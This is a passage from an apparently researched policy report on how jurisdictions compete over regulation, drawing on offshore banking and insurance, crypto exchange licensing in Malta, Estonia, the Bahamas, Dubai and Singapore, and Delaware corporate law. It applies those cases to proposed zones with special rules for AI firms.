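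Bermuda left its hundreds of captives under lighter rules. The Cayman Islands decided not to seek equivalence, because its insurers mostly served American customers, such as hospitals that needed malpractice cover. The European law therefore led Bermuda to tighten its rules for big exporters, but it didn't change the rules for Bermuda's captives or for Cayman. This is strong evidence for a California effect, because it rules out the simpler explanation that every island was tightening its rules at the time.

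The effect of competition on rules depends on where customers are, and Bermuda's business has since changed. American life insurers, many with links to private equity firms, have moved hundreds of billions of dollars of pension and annuity obligations to reinsurers on the island, partly because its rules let them hold less capital against some of these obligations. Bermuda tightened those rules again in 2024, and some new reinsurers have chosen Cayman instead. Competition can therefore lead the same island to tighten its rules in one line of business and put pressure on it to loosen them in another.

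### What studies of banks have measured

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tested whether banks move money to countries with lighter rules. They tracked what banks from 26 countries had lent to or invested in 120 other countries from 1996 to 2007, and compared the changes with surveys of each country's banking rules. On average, one country's banks increased their total lending and investment in another by about 2.9% a year.

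Money moved towards countries with lighter rules. Other things equal, inflows to the country with the lightest limits on bank activities such as selling insurance or property could be expected to grow 2.25 percentage points a year faster than inflows to the country with the heaviest limits. When a country's capital rules were stricter by a typical amount (one standard deviation), its banks' foreign business grew about 1 percentage point faster and foreign banks' business there grew about 0.8 points slower.

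Houston and colleagues also looked at where 301 large banks had subsidiaries. On average, a bank had a 6% chance of having one in any given country. That chance rose by about 6 percentage points for each step, on a four-step scale, by which its home country was stricter about banks owning other kinds of company, so one step roughly doubled the average chance.

Light rules did much less to attract money to countries with poor legal institutions. The table shows how many percentage points a year faster money flowed for each point by which the sending country's rules were stricter than the receiving country's. "Strong" countries are those in the better half of the sample for lenders' rights, property rights and sharing of credit records.

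| Difference in rules | Strong legal institutions | Weak legal institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on banks' activities | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| Strength of outside audits | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| Limits on owning other companies | 1.93 | 0.92 |
| Capital rules | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The figures of 0.12 and 0.22 are too small to distinguish from zero. The contrast is much smaller for capital rules, so good courts seem to matter most for some kinds of arbitrage. Institutions also had a large effect of their own. In a separate estimate for receiving countries, a typical improvement in lenders' rights went with inflows growing 6 points faster, more than twice the gain from having the lightest limits on activities instead of the heaviest.

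The direction of cause is uncertain, because governments may change their rules in response to flows of money. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each country's rules from things that money can't change, such as its latitude and the share of years since 1776 in which it had been independent. That works only if latitude affects bank lending solely through the rules, which is doubtful. More tellingly, most countries tightened their limits on banks' activities between 1999 and 2006, even as banks practised arbitrage by moving money to countries with lighter rules, so most governments weren't racing to loosen these limits.

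*Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, by Andrew Karolyi and Alvaro Taboada, covers 7,297 domestic and 916 cross-border bank acquisitions from 1995 to 2012. Buyers in cross-border deals tended to come from countries with stricter rules, but they didn't necessarily choose the countries with the weakest supervision. The target bank's share price rose more on the announcement when the buyer came from a stricter country. Karolyi and Taboada conclude that buyers were mostly escaping costly restrictions or bringing better supervision with them, rather than looking for places to take reckless risks.

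Share prices alone can't support that conclusion. Shareholders also gain when a bank takes risks whose losses will fall on taxpayers, so a price rise doesn't show whether a deal was good for everyone else.

*The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (Temesvary, 2015) followed the most international American banks in 82 countries from 2003 to 2013. In any given period, a bank had about a 4.9% chance of entering a new country. Capital rules stricter than America's lowered that chance by about 0.3 percentage points for each point on the index, and stricter disclosure rules lowered it by 1.3. Stricter limits on banks' activities made entry more likely, but the banks then lent less through their local offices.

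Banks could also avoid a country's rules by lending to its customers from abroad. American banks' direct lending from the United States, under American rules, grew 5 to 6 percentage points a year faster where the host's capital rules were stricter. A strict host that doesn't control foreign loans may therefore still bear their risk but no longer supervise them. These estimates are less reliable than they look, because Temesvary tested the rules one at a time and reported only those with significant results.

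### Are offshore centres badly supervised?

Morriss and Henson (2013), in *Regulatory Effectiveness & Offshore Financial Centers*, compare regulators' staff and budgets across countries and don't find offshore centres lax. Critics often use these figures to conclude that an island with thousands of funds and a small agency must be lax, but Morriss and Henson argue that they are a poor measure of how well a regulator works. Bermuda's banks, for example, held far more capital than the law required when the International Monetary Fund examined them. Morriss acknowledges support from the Cayman Islands' financial regulator, whose reputation is at stake, so the work is better read as a careful case for one side.

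The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, describes a race to the bottom in which havens compete to offer secrecy and low tax while ordinary taxpayers elsewhere make up the lost revenue. It focuses mainly on tax and secrecy, whereas Morriss and Henson write mostly about supervision, so both could be partly right. The group doesn't blame only islands, and its 2022 ranking of financial secrecy put the United States first.

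Stanford International Bank is the hardest case for defenders of competition between financial centres. Allen Stanford, a Texan, first ran a bank in Montserrat. When the authorities there moved to revoke its licence around 1990, he took the business to Antigua, where he became a major employer and lent money to the government. He also helped rewrite the island's banking laws, and in 1999 the US Treasury warned American banks that Antigua had weakened its controls on money laundering. His bank took about $7 billion in deposits, which it claimed to have invested safely, and used new customers' money to pay earlier ones. Antigua's chief financial regulator took bribes to help hide the fraud, which collapsed in 2009.

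The Stanford case fits the race-to-the-bottom account almost completely. Stanford's bank left a place that was tightening its rules for Antigua, which would loosen them, and about 18,000 customers, mostly in the United States and Latin America, bore the losses. But American regulators also failed. Examiners at the Securities and Exchange Commission had suspected fraud since 1997, and the agency didn't sue until 2009. Stanford sold many of the deposits through an office in Houston, so Antigua's weak regulation alone can't explain why he lasted so long.

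The financial crisis of 2008 is harder for the critics to blame on offshore centres. The largest failures and rescues involved firms based in the United States or Britain, such as Lehman Brothers, AIG and Royal Bank of Scotland. Companies registered in Cayman did own many of the mortgage investments that went bad, but bankers in New York and London designed and sold those investments. AIG had found an easier regulator without going offshore. It owned a small savings bank, which made the American agency for savings banks its main supervisor, and that agency gave little attention to the London unit that nearly destroyed the company.

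Iceland comes closer to what the critics fear, though it wasn't thought of as a haven. European rules let Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, open a branch in Britain with Iceland as its main supervisor. Its online accounts, sold as Icesave, attracted more than 300,000 British savers, roughly Iceland's population. When the bank failed in October 2008, Iceland couldn't cover their losses, and the British government repaid them. Iceland had been supervising a risk that fell mostly on a larger country, as South Dakota had with credit cards.

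### What carries over to AI

Landsbanki and Citibank could both serve customers in a stricter place while following the rules of a more relaxed one. Most AI laws, like the EU's AI Act, don't let AI firms do this. That could change if governments accepted each other's approvals, or if an American federal law let a developer follow only its home state's rules nationwide.

The lending results also suggest that a place with weak AI rules and unreliable courts, such as Próspera, would probably attract few serious firms. Singapore or Abu Dhabi could attract many more by cutting its safety rules, because firms already trust their courts and contracts.

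Money can leave a country in seconds, so a country that hosts bank deposits risks more by tightening its rules than one that hosts a finished data centre. A trained model is a set of files, so it moves more like money. A developer that rents chips in several countries can switch its customers to another site in hours.

Bank failures are also much easier to see than harm from AI. A failing bank stops paying its customers on a particular day, and accountants can add up what is missing. Even so, the Stanford fraud went on for years after American examiners first suspected it. Harm from AI may leave no such record, because a thief who steals a model leaves the original in place, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack won't say which one helped.

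Supervisors also have capital ratios, which give a rough warning before a bank fails and let one country check another's work. Bermuda could prove its case to the EU partly with insurers' balance sheets. AI regulators have no agreed measure of how safely a developer tests or guards a model, so a zone that tightened its rules would struggle to prove it to a foreign regulator.

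## What happened when jurisdictions competed for crypto firms?

Crypto exchanges, which let customers buy, sell and store digital tokens, are the closest recent precedent for AI firms. They are young software companies with few fixed assets and customers worldwide, and several small states have written special laws to attract them. Most places that competed for these firms between 2018 and 2025 ended up with stricter rules than they started with, in some cases only after criminals had used the firms or customers had lost their money. Then the United States, the most important market, began to ease its rules.

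### Malta's law and Estonia's licences

Malta moved early, passing three laws for the crypto industry in 2018. The main one, the Virtual Financial Assets Act, took effect that November. Buttigieg and Cuyle (2025), who both work for Malta's financial regulator, point out in *The Changing Dynamics of Crypto Regulation* that no international or EU standard for crypto existed then. The act required anyone offering tokens to register a document describing them, and it required exchanges to get a licence and accept supervision. Malta had almost no written rules for crypto before these laws, and the government wrote them to attract business, not in response to a scandal.

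Malta attracted crypto firms, but many did not apply for a licence there. Binance, which soon became the world's largest exchange, said in March 2018 that it would open in Malta, but in February 2020 the regulator announced that it had never authorised the company. According to press reports that year, about 70% of the crypto firms operating in Malta on transitional terms hadn't applied for a licence.

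Estonia offered a cheap licence, at first for €345, and did little vetting of applicants. The table shows how many licences were valid. The figures up to 2022 come from the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (2023), which issued the licences.

| Date | Valid licences | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 603 | |
| End of 2019 | 1,234 | |
| End of 2020 | 473 | Stricter checks on customers |
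| End of 2021 | 382 | |
| End of 2022 | 148 | Much stricter law from March 2022 |
| 1 May 2023 | 100 | |
| 31 March 2026 | 32 | EU rules about to replace Estonia's |

The agency had warned about money laundering through these firms in its 2018 yearbook. Parliament responded by requiring the firms to check their customers as thoroughly as financial institutions do, and many lost their licences in 2020 as a result, according to NJORD's *What does it exactly mean to have the Virtual Currency service provider*. The agency concluded from its reviews in 2020 and 2021 that this wasn't enough. Estonia still had more licences than any other country after this first round of losses.

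Estonia's March 2022 law required more capital, outside audits and a real presence in the country. Only 135 firms had applied to renew their licences by the June deadline, according to Sorainen, a Baltic law firm, and the agency issued four new ones under the stricter rules. Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Tightens Authorization of Virtual Asset Services* (2023) reports that 389 licences ended, about half because the firms gave them up. That total is larger than the number of licences at the end of 2021, so the two figures must be based on different ways of counting.

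Many of these companies had hardly existed. Some applications named directors who didn't know they had been appointed, and several firms submitted identical business plans. Agents had also been getting licences and bank accounts for new companies and selling them as packages to foreigners. Estonia therefore lost less business than the fall in licences suggests.

Estonia's biggest loss was probably Garantex, an exchange with many Russian customers. It handled more than €5 billion of transactions a year and had failed to properly identify over 90% of its customers, according to the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit's *Garantex Europe OÜ lost right to provide virtual currency services* (2022). It surrendered its licence in February 2022. The total turnover of Estonia's licensed firms halved that year to about €5 billion. Garantex's departure could account for the whole fall, although crypto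 prices also collapsed. Garantex kept operating from Moscow until American and European police seized its websites in March 2025, so its departure from Estonia did not help the victims of the crimes it helped to finance.

Estonia tightened its rules, unlike the host in the two-zone example, which bears little of the harm and gains by being lax. Estonians held only 2% of the client assets at the country's crypto firms in March 2026, according to Estonian World's *The number of crypto companies in Estonia falls*. But Estonia had other things to lose. Danske Bank's Estonian branch had already been at the centre of a huge money-laundering scandal, and in 2022 MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's money-laundering evaluators, inspected the country. A bad result could have put Estonia on an international "grey list", making credit more expensive and payments abroad slower for everyone there.

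### What Estonia's stricter law missed

The 2022 law dealt mainly with money laundering, and the agency that enforced it had no power to check whether an exchange still had its customers' money. Zondacrypto, an exchange popular in Poland, held its Estonian licence from October 2020 until June 2026. From April 2026 its customers couldn't withdraw their funds, and a court in Tallinn declared the operator bankrupt on 27 August. It owed at least €431.9 million and had about €167,000, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zondacrypto była winna dłużnikom ponad 400 mln euro* (2026). Polish prosecutors estimate much lower losses, about €82 million across some 30,000 people, according to Magnusson, a law firm that represents creditors.

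Zondacrypto may have been insolvent since late 2022, when it reportedly lost access to about 4,500 bitcoin. The public had a warning, because no auditor could confirm that the company controlled its customers' assets for the years 2021 to 2023, according to the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec. Meanwhile, the company ran cryptocurrency courses for Polish police and prosecutors.

In 2026 a common EU law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), replaced both countries' regimes. Malta's old terms ended on 30 June, according to MFSA's *VFA Licence and Transition to CASP under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Act* (2026), a letter from the regulator to company boards. KPMG (2026) counted about 216 firms with the new licence that month, compared with more than 1,200 that had operated under national rules.

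A MiCA licence from one member state is valid in all of them, so countries compete over who approves firms instead of over what the law requires. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), Estonia's financial supervisor had not yet approved any firm in March 2026, but 67 firms from other EU countries were already serving Estonian customers. The approvals are concentrated in a few countries. In July 2025 the EU's securities regulator reviewed Malta's approval of one crypto firm and concluded that Malta should have examined the firm more thoroughly. Competition over MiCA approvals is a precedent for Ahern's worry that firms will look for the easiest AI sandbox in Europe.

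### FTX in the Bahamas

The Bahamas wanted a new industry after a 2019 hurricane and the pandemic badly damaged tourism. In 2020 its parliament passed the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, which put crypto firms under a single regulator, the Securities Commission. The act required registration, capital and controls against money laundering, so the rules became stricter here too, at least on paper.

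FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021. Hong Kong's government had proposed that year to license all exchanges and let them serve only professional investors, so FTX, like Allen Stanford when he left Montserrat, was leaving a place that was tightening its rules. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, praised the Bahamian act when the company announced the move. In *The Bahamas pulled out all the stops to be a global crypto hub* (Schwartz, 2022), Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, said the Bahamas would also have allowed trading with far more borrowed money than American rules did. FTX held a ground-breaking ceremony for a $60 million headquarters in April 2022, but construction never began.

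FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. It had secretly passed customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, and customers were short by about $8 billion. As it failed, FTX announced that it had let Bahamian customers withdraw their money while blocking everyone else. The Securities Commission denied having ordered this. A court in New York later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

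The Bahamian prime minister, Philip Davis, told parliament that the government had found no deficiencies in its rules. Two years later it replaced the 2020 act with a stricter one that covers, among other things, how firms store customers' assets and what they disclose. Lee Reiners, a lecturing fellow at Duke, writes in Duke University's *The Crypto Industry Wants America to Become the Bahamas* (2026) that the 2020 act had already restricted much of what FTX did. He thinks the main failure was in enforcement, because a small regulator couldn't supervise a company that operated worldwide, and Alameda wasn't regulated in the Bahamas at all, so stricter written rules may change less than they seem to.

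### Dubai and Singapore

Dubai created a dedicated crypto regulator, the Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA), in March 2022, eight months before FTX collapsed. FTX's local subsidiary was among the first companies VARA approved, and VARA suspended the approval when the parent failed. In February 2023, VARA published its detailed rulebooks, which cover the whole emirate except the Dubai International Financial Centre, which has its own financial regulator.

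The rules apply to crypto business "in or from Dubai", so a firm can't avoid them by serving only foreigners. Firms have still come. In 2025 the newspaper Aletihad reported more than 40 licensed firms and nearly AED 2.5 trillion (about $680 billion) of transactions so far that year, and the trade site Unlock Blockchain reported that VARA had issued its 50th licence by July 2026. VARA has also fined unlicensed firms, including 19 in one announcement. The largest of those 19 fines was AED 600,000 (about $163,000), which is small for a business that handles such sums.

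Singapore went furthest. From 30 June 2025, companies based there that dealt in payment or investment tokens only for customers abroad had to get a licence or stop. MAS, the financial regulator, said it would "generally" not issue one. According to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS clarifies position on regulation of digital token service providers*, MAS's reasons were that such firms carry higher money-laundering risks and that it can't effectively supervise a firm whose main activity is elsewhere. There was no transition period, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2025), but firms that serve customers in Singapore may also serve foreigners.

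Companies rushed to move staff out of Singapore before the deadline. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) replied that they should have seen the change coming, according to The Star's *MAS clarifies new digital token regulations* (2025). Press reports named Bitget and Bybit among the exchanges considering moving staff to Dubai or Hong Kong. Hong Kong had already dropped its plan to restrict exchanges to professional investors, and had let licensed exchanges serve the public since June 2023.

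Singapore turned these firms away, though by the logic of the two-zone example it should have welcomed them. They paid local salaries and rent, and any customer who lost money lived abroad. MAS acted as if Singapore would bear much of the harm, probably because a scandal would hurt the city's banks and funds, which are worth far more to it than a few exchanges. A place with little else to protect would have less reason to refuse them.

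### Did firms want clear rules or weak ones?

The crypto industry says that firms go where the rules are clear. After FTX failed, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the American exchange Coinbase, said that 95% of trading had gone offshore because the US securities regulator, the SEC, had failed to provide clarity at home. Dirk Bliesener, a German banking lawyer interviewed in Hodge's *Cryptocurrencies* (2023), said that good regulation would become a competitive advantage as large institutions began to buy crypto. Coinbase had just received a full licence in Singapore, where the regulator had licensed only 14 crypto firms and turned down most applicants.

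Reiners disagrees, arguing that the SEC's position was clear all along because two successive chairmen had said that most tokens were securities. He says FTX went to the Bahamas because its law for crypto firms was less strict than American securities law.

Part of the disagreement is about what "clarity" means. A firm may want to know what the law is, or it may want a law that allows what it already does. Estonia's experience comes closest to separating these two motives. Its licensing law was reasonably clear before and after 2022, but it became much stricter, and most firms left. Malta's law was clear and fairly demanding from the start, and few firms completed the licensing process. These cases suggest that leniency mattered more than clarity to most small firms. Larger exchanges with a reputation to protect sometimes chose stricter places, which looks more like specialization.

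Critics of the industry say that harm comes first and rules tighten only after a scandal. This fits the Bahamas well and Estonia fairly well, since Estonia's regulator warned about the risk four years before a law dealt with most of it. It doesn't fit Malta or Dubai. Singapore is in between. According to the law firm Charltons Quantum, Singapore's regulator, MAS, had signalled its position on overseas business since February 2022, before that year's big failures. But two of the failed firms, Terraform Labs and Three Arrows Capital, had links to Singapore, and their collapse may explain why MAS refused almost everyone.

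### The United States eases its rules

US policy shifted in favor of crypto firms in 2025. President Trump, who had promised to make the United States the "crypto capital of the planet", took office in January, and the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase the next month. In July Congress passed a law on stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value. The House also passed a broader bill that month, the CLARITY Act, which would move much of the oversight of crypto trading from the SEC to the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The Senate Banking Committee planned to vote on its own version in January 2026 but postponed the vote the night before, after Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, publicly withdrew his support. It rescheduled the vote for 14 May.

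Some firms moved towards the looser rules. OKX, an exchange that pleaded guilty in February 2025 to operating in the United States without a licence, opened an American headquarters in California that April.

Reiners argues that the Senate's proposals copy the Bahamian model, because they too would create special categories for crypto under a regulator the industry prefers. He puts the CFTC's requested budget for 2026 at about $400 million, with some 640 full-time staff, compared with about $2 billion and 5,000 staff at the SEC. He also quotes Timothy Massad, a former CFTC chairman, who warned Congress that lawyers would spend "huge amounts of time" finding ways to exploit the House bill.

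Supporters such as the Republican congressman French Hill reply that the House's earlier bill would have required firms to protect customers' assets and limit conflicts of interest, which FTX failed to do. The stablecoin law also now requires issuers to hold safe reserves worth as much as their tokens. The comparison with the Bahamas is also imperfect because many customers of American exchanges are Americans, so the United States would bear a large share of any losses, and its courts and prosecutors can reach the firms. Reiners's point about staff is harder to answer, because the Bahamas also had rules against much of what FTX did.

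Lost business alone doesn't seem to explain the change in American policy. Exchanges had been going offshore for years while the SEC kept suing those that stayed, and the policy changed when a new president took office. The crypto industry had also spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. But looser American rules could put pressure on other hosts to relax theirs. A small state has a reason to be stricter than its rivals when its firms need access to a large market with strict rules, as Bermuda's insurers did. That reason weakens if the large market relaxes its rules.

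### Crypto customers could see their losses

A crypto exchange's failure, like a bank's, becomes obvious when it stops paying its customers. FTX stopped paying about 14 months after it arrived in the Bahamas, and everyone with an account knew what they had lost. Administrators could list the victims and later repaid most of them at least what their accounts were worth in dollars on the day FTX went bankrupt. Even so, Zondacrypto seems to have kept operating for more than three years after losing most of its customers' money.

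Money laundering is a better comparison for many AI harms, because its victims aren't the exchange's customers. A pensioner whose stolen savings passed through the crypto exchange Garantex had probably never heard of it. Similarly, someone rejected by a biased hiring system isn't a customer of the company that made it, and may never learn that a machine made the decision.

Concern for reputation, which seems to have influenced Estonia and Singapore, is also weaker when nobody can trace a harm to a particular AI firm, because nobody will then blame the place that hosts it. FTX embarrassed the Bahamas within days of its collapse because everyone knew where it was based.

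## Could one zone become the Delaware of AI?

Curaçao and Estonia lost most of the business that their special laws had attracted, but Delaware has kept its business for more than a century. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in this state of a million people, though few have their main offices there. A zone might repeat this success with company law and contracts for AI firms. Doing the same with safety rules would be much harder, because they protect people who never chose the zone's law.

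### How Delaware won the business

In the 1890s, companies looking for permissive laws incorporated in New Jersey. The state let one company own shares in another, which most states forbade, so a large industrial group could run all its businesses through one parent. Delaware copied New Jersey's statute in 1899 and charged lower fees. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, who was about to become president, pushed through seven antitrust laws that banned much of what had attracted the companies. Delaware still offered nearly the same terms New Jersey had, and many companies moved there. New Jersey repealed most of the new laws within a few years, but the incorporation business didn't return. The state's most famous remaining company, ExxonMobil, moved its registration to Texas in July 2026 (Walter 2026, *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas*).

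Delaware first attracted companies by keeping its corporate law lax when a rival state made its own stricter. It kept them with advantages that take longer to copy. The Court of Chancery, which dates from 1792, hears company disputes without a jury. In written decisions, its judges have answered thousands of detailed questions, such as what a board must do when it receives two takeover bids. Law schools across the country teach Delaware law, so a lawyer in Chicago and an investor in Boston can agree on a deal without studying a new statute. Each company that registers there adds to the cases and makes the next company more likely to come.

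Fees give Delaware a strong reason to look after this business. Franchise taxes, which companies pay each year for being registered, and similar fees from partnerships and limited liability companies supplied 26.6% of the state's net revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Justin Fox's Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). Spotlight Delaware (2026) gives the usual range as 25–30%. The state's official forecasters, DEFAC (2026), put that year's net amount at about $1.89 billion, or roughly $1,800 per resident. Bouthier (2026), in *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy*, reports a higher share, more than a third of the operating budget, probably because it includes other income from companies. She adds that less is known about the effect on jobs, which the state recently asked the University of Delaware to study.

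### Race to the bottom, race to the top, or no race

William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, started the modern debate with *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that managers choose where a company registers, so a state that wants fees will write laws that favour managers over shareholders. Other states then have to do the same or lose companies. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

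Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that investors would notice laws that favor managers at their expense. Suppose a state's law lets managers take $5 of every $100 a company is worth. Investors who know this will pay only $95 for every $100, so a founder who registers there gets less for the shares. Companies that pay more for capital also do worse against their competitors and become easier to take over. Managers therefore have reasons to choose states whose laws investors like, and states that want fees have reasons to write such laws.

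In *Law as a Product* (1985), Roberta Romano, also at Yale, added an explanation of why companies trust Delaware. The state relies heavily on franchise taxes, so it has a lot to lose by turning against the companies that pay them. Its constitution also requires a two-thirds vote of both legislative chambers to change company law, which makes sudden changes harder. Romano found that companies often moved to Delaware just before a large transaction, such as a merger or a first sale of shares to the public, and that share prices rose on average when they announced the move.

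Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard argued in 1992 that both sides could be right about different rules. Winter's mechanism is strongest when a founder is about to sell shares. It is weaker after a company has its shareholders' money, especially for rules on takeovers, where managers may gain a great deal from protection that costs each investor little.

In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubted that states competed much for company registrations. They pointed out that no state except Delaware earned meaningful revenue from registrations or made a serious effort to win them. Most states' taxes on companies hardly depended on where a company was registered. A rival would also have had to spend years building a court and a body of decisions, with no certainty that companies would register there.

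### Are Delaware companies worth more?

Robert Daines tested the first two views with share prices in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001). He compared listed companies from 1981 to 1996 using Tobin's Q, which divides a company's market value by roughly what it would cost to replace its assets. By this measure, Delaware companies were worth up to about 5% more than similar companies elsewhere. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids. If Delaware helped managers to exploit shareholders, its companies should have had a lower Q.

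However, well-run companies may simply choose to register in Delaware more often. In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), Guhan Subramanian found that the premium came from small companies in the years up to 1996 and then vanished. Larger companies, which made up nearly all of the sample by value, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002.

These studies are evidence against a severe race to the bottom, since neither found that investors valued Delaware companies less than others. But they don't rule out a milder one, because if every state's law had become equally bad for shareholders, investors would value Delaware companies no less than the rest.

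### Texas, Nevada and SB 21

Delaware's lead came under attack after January 2024, when the Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. The state's Supreme Court later reversed the decision, but by then Tesla had moved its incorporation to Texas. Texas opened a business court in 2024, and in 2025 it let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, shareholders could need to hold $30 billion of shares to sue. Nevada makes directors liable only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud or intentional misconduct.

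Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law called SB 21. Its courts had recently held that a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder could escape close review by a judge only if both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. SB 21 made either approval enough for most of these deals, though a controlling shareholder who wants to buy out everybody else still needs both. The law also limited which internal documents shareholders can demand before they sue.

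A committee of practising lawyers, the Delaware Corporation Law Council, usually drafts changes to the state's corporate law, but SB 21 took a faster route through the legislature. Supporters said it made the law predictable again after surprising court decisions, while opponents called it a gift to controlling shareholders. The timing is consistent with a race to the bottom, because Delaware loosened its rules soon after a few prominent companies left for laxer states.

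Few companies had left when Delaware acted. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) counts a net loss of 11 large public companies between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025, after a net gain of four in the two years before. Delaware's share of companies going public fell from over 80% to 75%. More well-known companies have left since SB 21. Dell's shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2026 with 97% of the vote (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*), although Michael Dell's own shares carry extra votes. Walter also lists Coinbase, Dropbox and DoorDash among the companies that have left or plan to, and reports that nearly half of the companies leaving Delaware in 2026 chose Texas, up from one in six two years earlier.

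These losses barely affect the budget. In 2025 the largest companies each paid at most $250,000 in franchise tax. If all of the roughly 340 Fortune 500 companies registered in Delaware left, the state would lose about $85 million, less than 5% of its income from these taxes. Smaller entities supply most of the money, and new ones are still registering. More than 130,000 LLCs and partnerships and 24,000 corporations were new to Delaware in 2025, according to WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers*. But DEFAC expects almost no growth in the franchise tax on corporations through 2028. In the budget for the 2027 fiscal year, the governor proposed raising another $81 million from corporate fees, according to the State of Delaware, so the state isn't competing on price.

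The larger threat is that lawyers stop recommending Delaware by default. According to Walter, that hasn't happened for start-ups, because venture investors still prefer it. Winter's mechanism probably explains part of the difference between start-ups and established companies. A start-up has to please investors before it gets their money, whereas the managers of Tesla or Dell already had it. The two main firms that advise shareholders on how to vote opposed ExxonMobil's move to Texas because it would make suing harder, but 71.3% of the votes were in favour.

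Texas has also had trouble because its promise to companies depends on who is in office. In November 2026 its voters replaced the three Republican judges on the appeals court that hears business cases and elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the business court's judges in 2028. Fox thinks this strengthens Delaware, since Texas earns so little from registrations that it has no financial reason to keep newly registered companies happy. This fits Kahan and Kamar's point about money, but Texas still tried hard to win companies, so states can evidently compete for reasons other than fees.

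The states may soon also compete over when shareholders can put proposals to a company's annual vote. The SEC is preparing to leave that decision to them, and investor advocates fear a race to the bottom, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game* (Hunter, 2026) reports that Delaware's lawyers' council took up the question on 9 November 2026.

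### Why company law is a special case

American courts apply the law of the state where a company is registered to disputes among its shareholders, directors and managers, wherever the company operates. A business in California can therefore choose Delaware's company law without opening an office in Delaware. Courts don't apply this rule to disputes with people outside the company. If a Delaware company's truck hits a cyclist in Ohio, the cyclist can rely on Ohio's law.

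Delaware has a reason not to treat shareholders badly, even though nearly all of them live in other states and the two-zone example would predict that it does. If its law harmed them, investors could refuse to buy the shares or pay less for them, so the company that chose the law would bear the cost. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack can't penalize the developer this way, because they never bought anything from it. A state or zone with weak safety rules could therefore attract AI firms without exposing them to this penalty.

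Company law generally protects shareholders from having to pay a company's debts, so if a small AI firm does more damage than it can pay for, its victims bear the rest. Company law also determines who controls a developer and what its directors may consider. In Delaware and some other states, a firm can become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI's main company and Anthropic both use this form. The form binds firms only loosely, because in general only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose. In August 2025 CNBC reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had dropped its status as a Nevada benefit corporation the year before without announcing it.

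### The courts of Dubai and Abu Dhabi

The UAE's two financial free zones have the closest thing to Delaware's court outside the older financial centres. Both run commercial courts in English, with experienced judges from common-law countries such as England and Australia. Since 2011, companies with no link to Dubai have been able to choose the DIFC Courts in their contracts, which lets a court with few local companies build up cases. The DIFC Courts also have a division for disputes about digital technology, including AI.

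Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) adopted English common law, which gave it an established body of precedent. A UK Supreme Court judgment on company directors or software contracts, for example, also guides ADGM's judges. But ADGM offers little that London doesn't, apart from low tax and a location near Gulf investors.

Since January 2026, a change to the federal companies law has let UAE firms transfer their registration between the mainland and the free zones, or between emirates, without closing. Before that, a firm often had to set up a new company and move its contracts, licences and staff one by one. An AI start-up in Sharjah can now more easily move into DIFC when foreign investors ask for a common-law company, and it can leave just as easily if it dislikes DIFC's AI rules. Easier transfers make zones compete harder but don't determine what they compete on. In Delaware, easy movement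 led first to a lax statute and later to a good court.

### What an AI court or certifier would need

An AI court would need a steady supply of disputes that raise the same questions. Singapore's courts have already decided one such dispute. In 2017 a fault on the crypto exchange Quoine led a trading firm's software to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the firm sued. Singapore's highest court ruled for the firm in 2020. The judges decided whether the firm had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by looking at what its programmer knew when he wrote the software. Lawyers can now draft contracts with that test in mind, though it suits a simple trading program better than an AI agent whose behavior its makers can't predict.

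Other countries would also have to enforce the court's decisions. Most countries have signed a treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, but no treaty with similar reach covers court judgments, so a firm that wins in Dubai may have to argue its case again in the country where the loser keeps its money. The court could also mostly decide only cases between parties that had agreed to use it, such as disputes about computing power, data licences or investments. A patient in Germany harmed by a diagnostic system would normally sue in Germany.

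A certifier of safe AI would face these problems and a worse one, dependence on a few clients for its income. Delaware can rule against any single company because even its largest taxpayers each supply little more than one ten-thousandth of its franchise income. Only a handful of firms build the most capable AI models. If five of them paid equal fees to a certifier, refusing one would lose it a fifth of its income. Romano argues that dependence on fees makes a host trustworthy to firms, but here that dependence would work against the public. Investors counter this pressure in company law, but nobody with a similar financial interest would push a certifier to be strict unless it had to pay for its mistakes or foreign regulators could stop recognising its certificates.

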